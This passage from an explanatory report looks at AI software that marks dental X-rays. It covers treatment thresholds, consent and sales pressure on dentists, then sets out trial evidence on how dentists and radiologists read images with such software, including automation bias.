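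For oral cancer, by contrast, if missing a case is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, the dentist should refer the patient even when the chance of cancer is only about 1%. Most oral cancers start in the soft lining of the mouth, which a bitewing doesn't show, so software that marks teeth on X-rays can't be expected to find them. In March 2026 the ADA reaffirmed that clinical examinations are important for finding oral cancer early, according to ADA News' *ADA reaffirms importance of clinical exams in early oral cancer detection* (2026). Dental News' *ADA warns* adds that the recommendations include referral to a specialist to avoid a delayed diagnosis.

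### Consent

The patient also has a say. To give meaningful consent, they need to know how sure the dentist is, what the options are (including waiting), what each one costs and what could go wrong with it.

For a high-risk patient with an intact E2 lesion, fluoride is cheap and leaves the tooth whole, but it depends on the patient using it and coming back. Resin infiltration needs a longer appointment and costs more, and the patient's insurance may not cover it. A filling removes some healthy tooth. The choice also depends on preferences that the X-ray doesn't show. Someone who dreads the drill may prefer fluoride and extra check-ups, while someone about to spend two years abroad might reasonably choose infiltration now.

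AI marks can help with this conversation, because most patients can't read an unmarked X-ray. Schuhmacher writes that she has often seen confused patients become confident once she showed them what she saw and let them ask questions. But the marks can also make a recommendation harder to refuse. An outline shows where the software detected something, and it may look just as alarming around decay that stopped years ago as around active decay. So the dentist has to explain what the examination found and, separately, why it does or doesn't call for treatment.

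There is little evidence on how patients respond to marked X-rays. Slashcheva, Schroeder and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence-produced radiographic enhancements in dental clinical care*, 2025) surveyed 25 patients at Apple Tree Dental, a non-profit group in Minnesota that uses Overjet. After seeing the marks on their own X-rays, 92% planned to go ahead with the recommended treatment. One clinician treated all the patients, handed them the survey in the treatment room and guided them through it, so they may have felt some pressure to agree. There was also no comparison group. Even if the 92% figure is reliable, it doesn't show that patients understood the alternatives.

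Before using the software, 36.8% of dentists expected it to make patients more likely to accept treatment than X-rays alone would. About four months later, 27.8% of the dentists who responded thought it did.

### Could software with the full record decide?

Most of the software described so far analyzes only the X-ray, but that could change. ADA's *The Future of Dental Practice Management* describes software that combines images, charts and patient records, and labels decay and other findings with treatment options. *Artificial Intelligence Integrated with Intraoral Digital Imaging in Dental Caries Detection* concludes that AI's greatest potential is to guide treatment planning independently in the future.

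The table sets out how far a complete record could take such software.

| Question | What the record could supply | What someone has to do in person |
|---|---|---|
| Is the decay active? | Earlier X-rays, past decay, diet, medicines | Dry the tooth, look at it and feel its surface |
| Has the surface broken? | A recent examination note or photograph | Separate the teeth and look |
| Is gum disease active? | Earlier probing charts, smoking history | Measure the pockets and check for bleeding |
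| Has the pulp died? | Reported symptoms, past treatment | Tap the tooth and test it with cold |
| What does the patient want? | Choices they made before | Talk to them |

Software with all of this information could compare a shadow across several years of X-rays, estimate the patient's risk and apply the same treatment threshold every time. Because many dentists drill early, such software might well recommend fewer unnecessary fillings than they do. But it would have to allow for differences in the angle of the X-rays, which can make unchanged decay look larger or smaller.

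If nobody has tested the pulp, the record has no result for the software to use, and the software shouldn't treat the blank as normal. An old probing chart can be just as misleading if the patient's gums have since worsened. Someone in the room therefore still has to collect the missing information, although it needn't always be a dentist. Hygienists already measure pockets, for example.

Examination also has to come before the X-ray. WSDA's *New ADA recommendations confirm dental imaging most effectively used in moderation* (2026) reports that dentists should check the patient's history, earlier X-rays and current examination findings before they order new images. A practice that took X-rays first and relied on the software's results to decide who needed an examination would reverse the recommended order.

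### Joanna Stern's deep cleaning

Joanna Stern, a technology journalist, received conflicting advice about an AI finding while researching her 2026 book *I Am Not a Robot*. As she told The Jordan Harbinger Show, a new dentist used Pearl to show her plaque and tartar (calculus) on her teeth and recommended a deep cleaning in four treatments, for a couple of thousand dollars. Stern had never needed one before, so she saw another dentist, who had the same software. He agreed that it showed tartar, but he took measurements and told her she didn't need the deep cleaning.

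Stern never had the treatment. Landymore reports in *Dentists Are Using AI to Scare Patients Into Unnecessary Dental Work* that several other dentists disagreed with the recommendation and thought better home care would help. Stern credits the software with clearly showing a cavity, which she had filled.

Her account is journalism and can't show how often this happens. She came to believe that the first practice was using AI to sell her treatment, but a dentist can recommend too much treatment without that motive. Landymore's article quotes Stern below its headline as saying "It's happening almost everywhere", but in the original interview she was talking about how widely dentists use AI. She told Harbinger that practices use it to justify more aggressive treatment "in some places, not all".

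Other patients differ on whether a deep cleaning helped them. Harbinger said that one of his dentists had let deposits build up for years. A new dentist recommended a deep cleaning, a second opinion supported it, and Harbinger was glad he had it. Eric Topol, a doctor and researcher, told Stern in StationLM's *Joanna Stern* (2026) that he went through with a deep cleaning and thought it did nothing for him.

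Pearl's chief executive, Tanz (2026), replies in *AI in Dentistry* that the dentists disagreed only about treatment, not about the software's findings or the diagnosis. He adds that Pearl's AI doesn't diagnose, and that disagreement between dentists is an old problem. When the company asked 136 dentists to review 11 X-rays, they never agreed unanimously. Schuhmacher, also responding to the book, accepts that the claim of AI-driven upselling "may sometimes be true" but says that good practice is the dentist's responsibility.

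Tanz is probably right that the tartar was real. But deep cleaning treats gum disease, and tartar on an X-ray doesn't establish that a patient has gum disease requiring it. The second dentist's measurements bear directly on that question, so the disagreement may well have been about both the diagnosis and the treatment.

### How sales targets discourage dentists from rejecting marks

Schuhmacher's answer depends on dentists being free to make their own decisions, but Stern reports that managers put pressure on some of them. She told Harbinger that at many dental service organisations, companies that buy up or run groups of practices, managers look at the AI results and ask dentists why they didn't fill the cavities the AI marked, even when the dentist had planned to wait. According to Landymore, Stern heard about this from people who worked in dental offices. Like her own experience, these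 reports don't show how common this pressure is.

AI makes this kind of pressure possible. Without it, a manager could count the fillings a dentist did but had no simple way to count the ones the dentist had decided against. The software creates a separate list of findings, which the manager can compare with the treatments the practice billed for. Any difference then looks like lost income. A dentist who has a sales target, or is paid according to the treatment they do, has a reason to accept the software's marks, because rejecting one brings in less money and may lead to an awkward conversation.

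A good dentist will leave many marks untreated. Some marks will be wrong, as more than a third of Diagnocat's were in the Cyprus test, and many correct ones will be on early decay that guidelines recommend monitoring. A manager who expects a filling for every mark is therefore, in effect, asking for unnecessary treatment. Insurers' use of AI adds another set of financial interests.

Some of the marketing encourages managers to see marks as sales. Pearl promises on its website, as quoted by Landymore, that its software will catch "37 percent more disease and deliver 24 percent more care". It also advertises a morning report that highlights "potential treatment opportunities". On The Jameson Files, a dental podcast, a speaker describes AI producing a full report of a practice's "undiagnosed treatment". Using that term for a marked area assumes that the patient needs treatment before a dentist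 has examined them.

A company with many practices can also have legitimate reasons to use such reports, such as finding dentists who regularly miss deep decay. PDS Health (2026), which supports more than 1,100 US practices, presents its adoption of Pearl, including practice-level reporting, as a way to make diagnosis more consistent. Its announcement doesn't mention treatment targets.

Apple Tree Dental's managers had a similar tool, an Overjet dashboard that tracked how often staff used the software and how often patients accepted treatment. But more than 85% of Apple Tree's patients have public insurance, which pays less than their care costs, so the group has little to gain from selling extra fillings. The same dashboard would put much more pressure on a dentist whose employer profits from fillings and sets a target for them.

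## What trials found when dentists read X-rays with AI

To measure how well dentists read X-rays with AI, researchers ask them to read X-rays with and without it and score their answers against a reference standard. Accuracy figures for the software alone don't show this. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign which dentists use the software or which X-rays they use it on. Several dental trials have used a crossover design, in which every dentist reads both with and without AI. A dentist who tends to mark too much will do so in both conditions, so the habit doesn't distort the comparison.

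### Shadows at the root tip

*Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies* (Pul, Tichy and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most rigorous of these trials. Thirty dentists in Germany and Turkey looked for periapical radiolucencies, or dark areas at root tips, on 50 panoramic X-rays, which show all the teeth and both jaws in one image. For each batch of five, the dentist drew a slip from an opaque envelope that decided whether to use dentalXrai Pro, a commercial AI product. Each dentist read every X-ray once, about half with AI.

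The reference standard was better than in most dental studies because every patient also had a CBCT scan within a week of the panoramic X-ray. Two experts read the scans and found a radiolucency at 106 of the 1,251 teeth.

AI more than halved the dentists' false marks, from 4.3% of healthy teeth to 2.0%, but it didn't help them find more disease. They found 46.0% of diseased teeth without AI and 45.8% with it. At those rates, a dentist reading all 50 X-rays would find about 49 of the 106 diseased teeth either way, but would make about 49 false marks without AI and 23 with it. The share of marks that were right rose from 48.7% to 68.6%. Overall accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 93.3%, because most teeth were healthy and the dentists left nearly all of those unmarked even without AI.

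The dentists missed more than half of the diseased teeth in both conditions, probably in part because some lesions showed only on the CBCT scans.

Pul and colleagues also cite earlier figures for the software alone, a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 87%. The gap between that 65% and the dentists' 46% does not show that the dentists rejected many correct marks. The 65% comes from a 2019 study of other X-rays, in which people set the reference standard by reading the same kind of flat image, so lesions visible only on CBCT did not count as missed.

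The specificity figure doesn't fit the trial either. Software that marked 13% of healthy teeth would have made about 149 false marks on the 50 X-rays, three times as many as an unaided dentist made. It's hard to see how such software would have halved the dentists' false marks. The paper doesn't report how the software performed alone on these X-rays, so readers can't tell how many of the dentists' missed lesions the software had marked.

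The results come from one clinic's X-rays, one imaging system and one product. All the patients had received a CBCT scan, so they may have had more disease than usual; 8.5% of their teeth had a radiolucency, compared with about 5% of teeth in general. Falk Schwendicke, the senior author, co-founded the company behind dentalXrai Pro, although according to the paper the work was independent of that role.

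### Early decay on bitewings

An earlier trial of different software had nearly the opposite result. Devlin, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *The ADEPT study*, asked 23 dentists to mark decay confined to the enamel on 24 bitewings. Twelve saw the marks of a program called AssistDent from the start and could delete them, move them or add their own. The other 11 used the same program with its marks switched off. The dentists with AI had higher sensitivity (75.8% vs. 44.3%) but lower specificity (85.4% vs. 96.3%).

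Suppose dentists read X-rays of 1,000 tooth surfaces, 100 of which have early decay. At those rates, without AI they find about 44 lesions and make 33 false marks (3.7% of 900), so 57% of their marks are right. With AI they find about 76 lesions but make 131 false marks (14.6% of 900), and the share of marks that are right falls to 37%. They therefore find about 32 more lesions and make 98 more false marks, or roughly three for each extra lesion.

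That exchange gets worse as decay becomes rarer. If d is the share of surfaces with decay, the number of extra false marks for each extra lesion found is

(0.146 − 0.037) × (1 − d) ÷ [(0.758 − 0.443) × d], or about 0.35 × (1 − d) ÷ d

In the trial's X-rays, 21% of the surfaces had early decay, and there were about 1.3 false marks for each extra lesion found. If 10% of surfaces had early decay, there would be about 3 false marks per extra lesion, and if 1% did, about 34.

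Devlin and colleagues argue that a false mark does little harm as long as dentists follow guidelines and don't fill teeth when the decay is only in the enamel. The patient may get advice or fluoride they didn't need. Catching one real lesion early may well justify three needless applications of fluoride. But many dentists don't follow the guidelines, and the trial measured only detection, so it can't show how often the extra marks would lead to unnecessary drilling.

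The reference standard probably favoured the dentists with AI. At least three experts read each X-ray, and a surface counted as decayed if any one of them marked early decay there. The same panel had labelled the X-rays used to train AssistDent, so the software had learned to mark decay the way this panel did, although the developers kept the trial's images out of the training set. Three of the four authors held positions at Manchester Imaging, the company that makes AssistDent.

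### What dentists planned to do

In *Artificial intelligence for caries detection* (2021), Sarah Mertens and colleagues recorded what dentists found and how they would treat it. Twenty-two dentists in Berlin each read 20 bitewing X-rays, 10 with an earlier version of dentalXrai Pro and 10 without AI. Sensitivity was 72% without AI and 81% with it, mainly because dentists found more enamel lesions. Specificity didn't change significantly.

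The dentists also chose invasive treatment, such as fillings, more often when they used AI. According to DrBicuspid's *AI system improves dentists' ability to detect caries*, invasive treatment rose from 17% to 24% of decisions for enamel lesions, and from 55% to 66% for lesions in the outer third of the dentine. Non-invasive treatment, such as fluoride varnish, also rose for enamel lesions, from 32% to 36%. These dentists therefore departed further from the guidelines on early decay when they used AI.

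Better detection may explain part of the increase, since a dentist can't plan a filling for decay they haven't seen. This explanation is weaker for the early dentine lesions, where AI didn't significantly improve detection. Some dentists may have become more willing to drill decay they would have found anyway, but the trial doesn't separate the two effects.

Mertens and colleagues suggested that manufacturers could add evidence-based treatment recommendations for each depth of decay. They hoped this would lead to "better, not necessarily more invasive care", as quoted in Dental Tribune's *Study highlights how artificial intelligence can be used for detection of caries*. Such recommendations might discourage fillings in enamel lesions, but dentists can't decide how to treat deeper decay from its depth alone.

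In the root-tip trial, by contrast, dentists chose slightly less invasive treatment with AI. They chose to wait and see in 23.0% of cases with AI and 20.7% without it, and chose root canal treatment or another invasive procedure in 26.8% with AI and 29.0% without it. They asked for further tests, such as a CBCT scan, in about half of cases either way.

The shift was small enough to be due to chance. A simple comparison gave a p-value of 0.265, and an analysis that allowed for differences between dentists gave 0.062. The paper's regression table lists a p-value below 0.05, and its abstract presents the shift as a finding, but the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests.

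Invasive choices may also have fallen by more than the percentages show. With AI, the dentists marked 1,095 teeth as diseased, compared with 1,450 without it. The paper doesn't make clear whether the percentages refer to marked teeth, but if they do, invasive choices fell from about 420 to 290.

Pul and colleagues think their result differs from that of Mertens and colleagues because AI led the dentists in their own study to mark fewer teeth as diseased, whereas decay software tends to lead dentists to mark more. This explanation seems plausible, so a practice that wants to know how a product will affect treatment should find out whether its dentists mark more or fewer teeth when they use it.

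### Why false marks rose in one trial and fell in another

A dentist using AI software may add a finding because the software marked it, or drop one because the software left the area unmarked. Adding findings tends to raise both sensitivity and the number of false marks, while dropping them tends to lower both.

In ADEPT, dentists without AI made an average of 38 marks each and those with AI made 84, so AI clearly led to more additions than removals. In the root-tip trial, the total number of marks fell by about a quarter with AI.

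In *Statistical validation of a deep learning algorithm for dental anomaly detection* (Van Leemput, Keustermans and Mollemans, 2024), seven dentists each read their own set of about 30 X-rays twice, once with AI and once without, four weeks apart. With AI, they found decay in 33 teeth where they had missed it without AI, and missed it in only three where they had found it without AI. They also wrongly marked 57 healthy teeth that they had left unmarked without AI, but left 40 unmarked that they had wrongly marked without it. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, because dentists don't always read the same X-ray the same way a month later.

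The table applies the rates from three trials to 100 diseased and 900 healthy surfaces or teeth. ADEPT counted surfaces and the other two counted teeth.

| Trial and task | AI | Diseased found | False marks | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues, enamel decay | No | 44 | 33 | 57% |
| | Yes | 76 | 131 | 37% |
| Van Leemput and colleagues, decay | No | 66 | 49 | 58% |
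| | Yes | 85 | 61 | 58% |
| Pul and colleagues, root-tip lesions | No | 46 | 39 | 54% |
| | Yes | 46 | 18 | 72% |

The task probably explains much of the difference. Enamel lesions are faint, so unaided dentists miss many that the software can point out. On panoramic X-rays, normal anatomy overlaps the root tips and can look like disease. About half of the marks unaided dentists made there were wrong, so the software could help by reducing false marks.

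The software's threshold also matters. Van Leemput and colleagues tuned their software to weight sensitivity twice as heavily as precision (positive predictive value), so it marked many doubtful areas, and only 46.7% of its own marks were right. The dentists evidently rejected many of the wrong ones, because their specificity across all six types of finding fell only from 94.5% to 92.7%, while their sensitivity rose from 60.7% to 85.9%. All three authors worked for Envista, which released the software. DentalXrai Pro lets dentists switch between a standard and a high-sensitivity mode, so those in the root-tip trial may not all have used the same threshold.

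The reference standards also affect the comparison. In ADEPT, each lesion was one that at least one expert had seen on the same X-ray the dentists read, so the software could in principle help them find every lesion. When CBCT was the reference standard, it revealed lesions that the panoramic X-rays may not have shown, which would have limited how far AI could raise sensitivity.

The trials also displayed the marks differently. AssistDent's marks were on the screen from the start, so a dentist who did nothing accepted them. In the Berlin trial, dentists assessed the plain X-ray first and could then switch the marks on. Showing marks first may encourage dentists to leave wrong ones in place, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Van Leemput's dentists also saw the marks from the start and made only a few more false marks. No trial in the table varied only one of these factors, so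 their relative importance is unknown.

The Berlin researchers also tracked the dentists' eyes in *Impact of artificial intelligence on dentists' gaze during caries detection* (Arsiwala-Scheppach, Castner and colleagues, 2023). Dentists with AI looked more often at teeth with fillings, with a median of 68 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 47 without it. They moved less often from one tooth to its neighbour, so their search was less systematic. The researchers describe this viewing as more efficient, but a tooth-by-tooth search helps a supervising dentist catch lesions in areas the software left unmarked. The comparison of search patterns used only six X-rays, so it is weak evidence either way.

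### Who benefits

The average result of the root-tip trial hides large differences between dentists with more and less experience.

| Years of experience | Dentists | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | False marks without AI | False marks with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 17 | 44.0% | 49.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| 11 to 15 | 6 | 46.9% | 42.6% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| More than 15 | 7 | 50.8% | 41.4% | 3.8% | 2.5% |

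The least experienced dentists improved on both measures. With AI, they found nearly as many lesions as the most experienced dentists did without it, and made half as many false marks.

The most experienced dentists made fewer false marks with AI but missed more disease. Across all 50 X-rays, their rates amount to about 15 fewer false marks and ten fewer lesions found. That is a bad trade if a missed infection does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up test. Their drop in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the middle group's smaller drop was not.

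But the most experienced group had only seven dentists, and the researchers had sized the trial to detect an overall effect. These dentists may also, by chance, have read different X-rays with AI than without it. The paper's predictive values and error rates imply that about 10% of the teeth they read with AI were diseased, compared with about 7% of those they read without it. Some X-rays had as many as nine lesions, so a few difficult images could have lowered the dentists' sensitivity with AI.

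Pul and colleagues suggest that AI can interfere with experienced dentists' pattern recognition, while less experienced dentists use it as a safety net. If so, some of the senior dentists may have dismissed real lesions because the software hadn't marked them. The trial didn't test this explanation, which is better studied by deliberately showing readers wrong AI output.

Other studies also show larger gains for beginners. In the second part of the study by Ibraheem and colleagues, 30 interns and 30 specialists each read five periapical X-rays, first without Second Opinion and then, a week later, with it. The interns' sensitivity for decay rose by 24 percentage points. The specialists' rose by 9, which was not statistically significant. Everyone read the X-rays without AI first, so seeing the same images a second time may account for some of the improvement. The interns were less accurate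 with AI than without it at spotting gaps at the edges of crowns.

*AI-Assisted Panoramic Radiography Enhances Caries Detection by Dentists*, a 2025 preprint, describes a randomised crossover trial with 402 panoramic X-rays. Among twelve dentists with up to three years' experience, sensitivity for decay was 67.4% without AI and 82.4% with it, while specificity hardly changed (97.2% and 97.4%). The trial included only three senior dentists, so it adds little evidence on whether AI helps or hinders them.

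The evidence that AI helps less experienced dentists is fairly consistent, at least on test X-rays. It is still unclear whether AI makes experienced dentists worse. A practice can't assume that its most senior dentist will be the best at supervising the software.

### Trials still to report

Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands has registered a trial designed mainly to measure how AI affects treatment decisions (*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Dentists' Decision-Making Process During Caries Detection*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva). About 25 practising dentists will read the same bitewing X-rays twice, a month apart, once with AI and once without. For each lesion they will choose no treatment, non-invasive treatment or a filling. The software marks decay but doesn't suggest treatment.

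The researchers will compare the dentists' choices with a reference standard, which should show whether any extra fillings were justified. A copy of the June 2025 registry record, hosted by Syfrah (2025), gives an expected completion date of June 2026. No results appear to have come out by early October 2026.

A second planned trial should add evidence on experience by comparing how AI affects early and experienced learners, both in the decay they find between teeth and in the treatment they choose. Syfrah lists a target of 60 participants and dates from June 2026 to May 2027.

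### The missing evidence on patients

In all of these trials, dentists read stored X-rays, and their decisions did not affect patients. None of the researchers followed patients to see whether reading with AI led to fewer deep cavities, unnecessary fillings or lost teeth.

Unlike in practice, the dentists also couldn't examine the patients. Van Leemput and colleagues expect dentists to check false marks at the patient's next visit and leave most of them untreated. If so, the trials overstate the harm from false marks, but they don't show how often dentists would make that check.

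Routine work differs from a trial in other ways. The dentists knew that researchers were scoring their answers, which may have made them more careful. They also saw a lot of disease. In the Envista study, 182 of the 218 X-rays had at least one of the six findings. A dentist who sees mostly healthy teeth, reads X-rays between appointments and has used the same software for months may check its marks differently. Iglesias-Pérez and colleagues note that the promising results for decay come particularly from controlled studies. Dentists did not read CBCT scans with AI in any of these trials, so the results may not apply to three-dimensional images.

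Pul and colleagues think a randomised trial in routine care is probably not feasible. It would be difficult, but researchers could randomise whole practices instead of individual X-rays, then count the fillings dentists placed and the lesions that grew. They would need to follow patients for several years, and by then the manufacturer might have replaced the software.

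## Why dentists can miss the software's mistakes

A dentist who reviews AI output can accept a wrong mark (an error of commission), for example by treating the shadow of two overlapping teeth as decay because the software outlined it. The dentist can also overlook disease that the software left unmarked (an error of omission), because an X-ray without outlines looks as if someone has already checked it. Both are forms of automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in aviation and other monitoring jobs made both kinds of error with automated systems that used no AI.

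Dentists misread X-rays without software too, so a mistake made with AI on the screen may not be automation bias. To measure the bias, researchers compare how accurately readers interpret the same images with wrong AI output and with no AI output. If dentists overlook a certain lesion 40% of the time without the software and 55% of the time when the software has left it unmarked, the software accounts for the extra 15 percentage points.

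### Why people stop checking

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. A dentist who sees the software's outline before studying the shadow starts from "decay" and needs a reason to change that judgment. Anchoring can also happen without a computer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label.

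The software's marks also change where dentists look. In the eye-tracking part of the Berlin decay trial, dentists using AI looked less often at teeth with neither decay nor fillings (a median of 25 fixations per X-ray, compared with 32 without AI). Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues suggest that these dentists may have felt less need to search systematically.

Looking at less of an image isn't always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists found breast cancer more accurately with AI even though their gaze covered less of the breast (9.5% vs. 11.1% without AI), according to the summary in *Sharper Screening*. They spent longer looking at the lesions. A narrower search is harmful when the software has missed something in the area that gets less attention.

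Dentists' trust in software grows with each correct output, and the software is right about unmarked surfaces nearly all the time. In the earlier example, where one in a hundred of the surfaces Overjet's product reads is decayed, a dentist would have to check more than 400 unmarked surfaces, or about 19 bitewings, for each lesion the software had missed. Nearly all of those checks find nothing, so they can come to feel unnecessary. A dentist who skips them may not learn of a miss until the decay has grown.

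Clinicians can also keep trusting software after it gets worse. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, who warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might not notice when an update changes it. Frequent errors can lower trust, though. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 94 radiographers and radiography students with software that was right on only 12 of 21 sets of bone X-rays, and the participants' trust in AI fell during the study.

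In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. They reported an automation bias rate of 7%, counting correct estimates that the experts abandoned after wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but when it happened, the experts seemed to rely more heavily on the wrong advice under time pressure, so their errors were worse.

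The effort of checking and correcting the software also affects whether its mistakes are caught. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The participants were labelling data, but some dental software also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. With AssistDent, dentists had to delete a mark if they disagreed with it but did nothing if they agreed. Checking a mark can take more work than deleting it, because the dentist may have to separate two molars and see the patient again some days later to find out whether a faint shadow between them is a hole.

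Dentists may also worry about blame. In *Automation bias*, a letter to the British Dental Journal, Mehrabanian (2026) argues that a clinician who rejects a correct AI output bears the whole responsibility, while one who accepts a wrong output can see it as the system's error. The letter gives no data, and this perception may not match the law.

### What dental studies have found

The dental experiment closest to a direct test concerns furcations, the places where the roots of a back tooth divide. Gum disease can destroy the bone there, which dentists call furcation involvement. This worsens the outlook for the tooth and can be a reason for gum surgery.

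In *Impact of explainable artificial intelligence assistance on clinical decision-making* (2022), Glick, Clayton and colleagues asked 41 dental students in Texas whether five molars had bone loss between the roots. Twenty students saw each X-ray alongside a copy on which software had coloured the suspected bone loss, and 21 saw only the X-ray. The software was right about four of the teeth. On the fifth, it marked bone loss where three periodontists (gum specialists) had agreed there was none. Students without the software tended to call that tooth healthy, while those with it tended to agree with the software, a statistically significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other four teeth, so the correct labels brought students little benefit to offset the error.

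This is weak evidence. It rests on one tooth, and the students answered remotely in an online survey. The researchers compared the two groups on five teeth. Even if the software had no effect, five independent tests at the usual 5% cut-off would have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one significant result.

The "wrong" label may have been right, because the periodontists' answers came from X-rays and their agreement before discussion was only moderate (0.63, where 1 is perfect). Furcations are very hard to judge from flat X-rays. In *A controlled study on the diagnostic accuracy of panoramic and peri-apical radiography*, ten experienced examiners and ten trainees graded 60 furcations this way and, judged against CBCT scans, got only about 20 right on average. The students' experiment still shows people following a label they couldn't easily check, which is when a supervisor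 is least useful.

A newer study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026), tested qualified dentists as well as students. In Amsterdam, 18 readers examined the same 25 bitewings twice, at least four weeks apart, first without AI and then with dentalXrai Pro. Three experienced dental radiologists had set the reference standard, finding decay on 152 surfaces and none on 217. The table converts the reported rates into numbers of surfaces.

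| Readers | AI | Decayed surfaces found (of 152) | False marks (on 217 healthy surfaces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six students | No | 90 | 11 |
| | Yes | 91 | 7 |
| Six general dentists | No | 109 | 17 |
| | Yes | 97 | 7 |
| Six dental radiologists | No | 119 | 20 |
| | Yes | 106 | 13 |
| Software alone | | 84 | 2 |

The average general dentist found 12 fewer lesions with AI and made about ten fewer false marks. The software missed many lesions but rarely marked healthy areas (55% sensitivity, 99% specificity), and the dentists' results shifted towards the same pattern. Their sensitivity fell from 72% to 64%, about halfway to the software's, and the dental radiologists' sensitivity fell by just as much.

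An earlier version of the same product had raised dentists' sensitivity in Berlin, so the effect can vary even within one brand. It probably depends on whether the software finds more decay than the dentist would alone. *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists*, apparently the published version of the panoramic trial described earlier, supports this. The software alone found more decay (79.2% sensitivity) than the unaided dentists did, and the dentists' sensitivity rose when they used it.

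In the Amsterdam study, AI also made readers more confident, whether they were right or wrong. Among students and general dentists, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed. That's a problem for supervision, because doubt prompts a dentist to look again or examine the tooth. Trainee radiologists showed something similar in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. When they changed their confidence in a reading but not the reading itself, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI over their first judgment.

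The drop in sensitivity is uncertain. Each group had only six readers, and the study's main measure, how closely readers matched the expert panel on the depth of decay, showed no significant change for dentists or radiologists. Everyone used AI in the second session, so some readers may have marked less the second time regardless of the AI. The study also relied on the software's own misses, which were on faint early lesions. Planting errors in its output would have given a cleaner test.

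There is even less evidence on automation bias in other kinds of dental imaging. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Segmentation*, a review of AI that finds root-tip lesions on CBCT scans, notes that none of its included studies examined it. *Beyond the Apex*, from the American Association of Endodontists, already calls automation bias "the real clinical risk", but for now that judgment rests mostly on evidence from other branches of medicine.

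### Radiologists with wrong AI output

Radiology researchers have chosen cases the software gets wrong, or altered its output, and measured how the people reading the images respond. All the experiments in this part come from outside dentistry.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product from Lunit. The product had missed the cancer in 14 cases, marked something in another 14 that had no cancer, and given correct output for the other 32.

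On the 14 cancers the software missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of these cancers alone, but only five or six when using software that hadn't flagged them. Readers' eyes also settled on fewer points per second in these cases (0.44 vs. 0.47), but this change is too small to explain much of the drop by itself.

Contrary to expectation, readers raised fewer false alarms when the software wrongly marked something, and specificity on those 14 cases rose from 21% to 39%. One case in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* may help explain this. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram without AI, but only two did when the software showed three marks on it with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

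Both results could also have arisen because readers had become more reluctant to call women back by the second round, when all of them used AI. More reluctant readers would find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms, whatever the software showed. A randomised order would have separated these effects. The researchers called it a pilot study and advised caution, but reluctance alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from ten cancers to five or six.

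AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a second experiment from 2026, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling them. When the radiologists saw an altered rating before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it after an initial reading, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

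Some of the 36.1% is probably ordinary disagreement, because the radiologists also got about 14% of the unaltered cases wrong when they read without AI. The second figure is more troubling for supervision, because these radiologists had already reached the right answer on their own and changed it a third of the time after seeing a plausible wrong one.

The two breast studies measured different things. Taib's readers raised fewer false alarms when the software showed wrong marks, although a typical reader still raised a false alarm in about 61% of those cases. Pesapane's readers often changed correct answers to match wrong ratings. Perhaps readers respond to a mark by inspecting that spot, whereas they see nothing obvious to refute in a rating that is off by one category.

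Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied false AI marks on brain scans in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. They showed nine radiologists five correct examples to build their trust in the AI. The radiologists then looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 scans, viewing the AI's marks first. Half of the scans had at least one false mark.

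Without AI, the least experienced readers rated the falsely marked spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings. With AI, they did so in only 7 of 30, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The most experienced readers rated the spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings, with or without AI.

Yet the same software helped the beginners, who found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Whether that gain justifies the extra scans depends on how much harm a missed aneurysm does compared with an unnecessary MRI. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark even when they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences.

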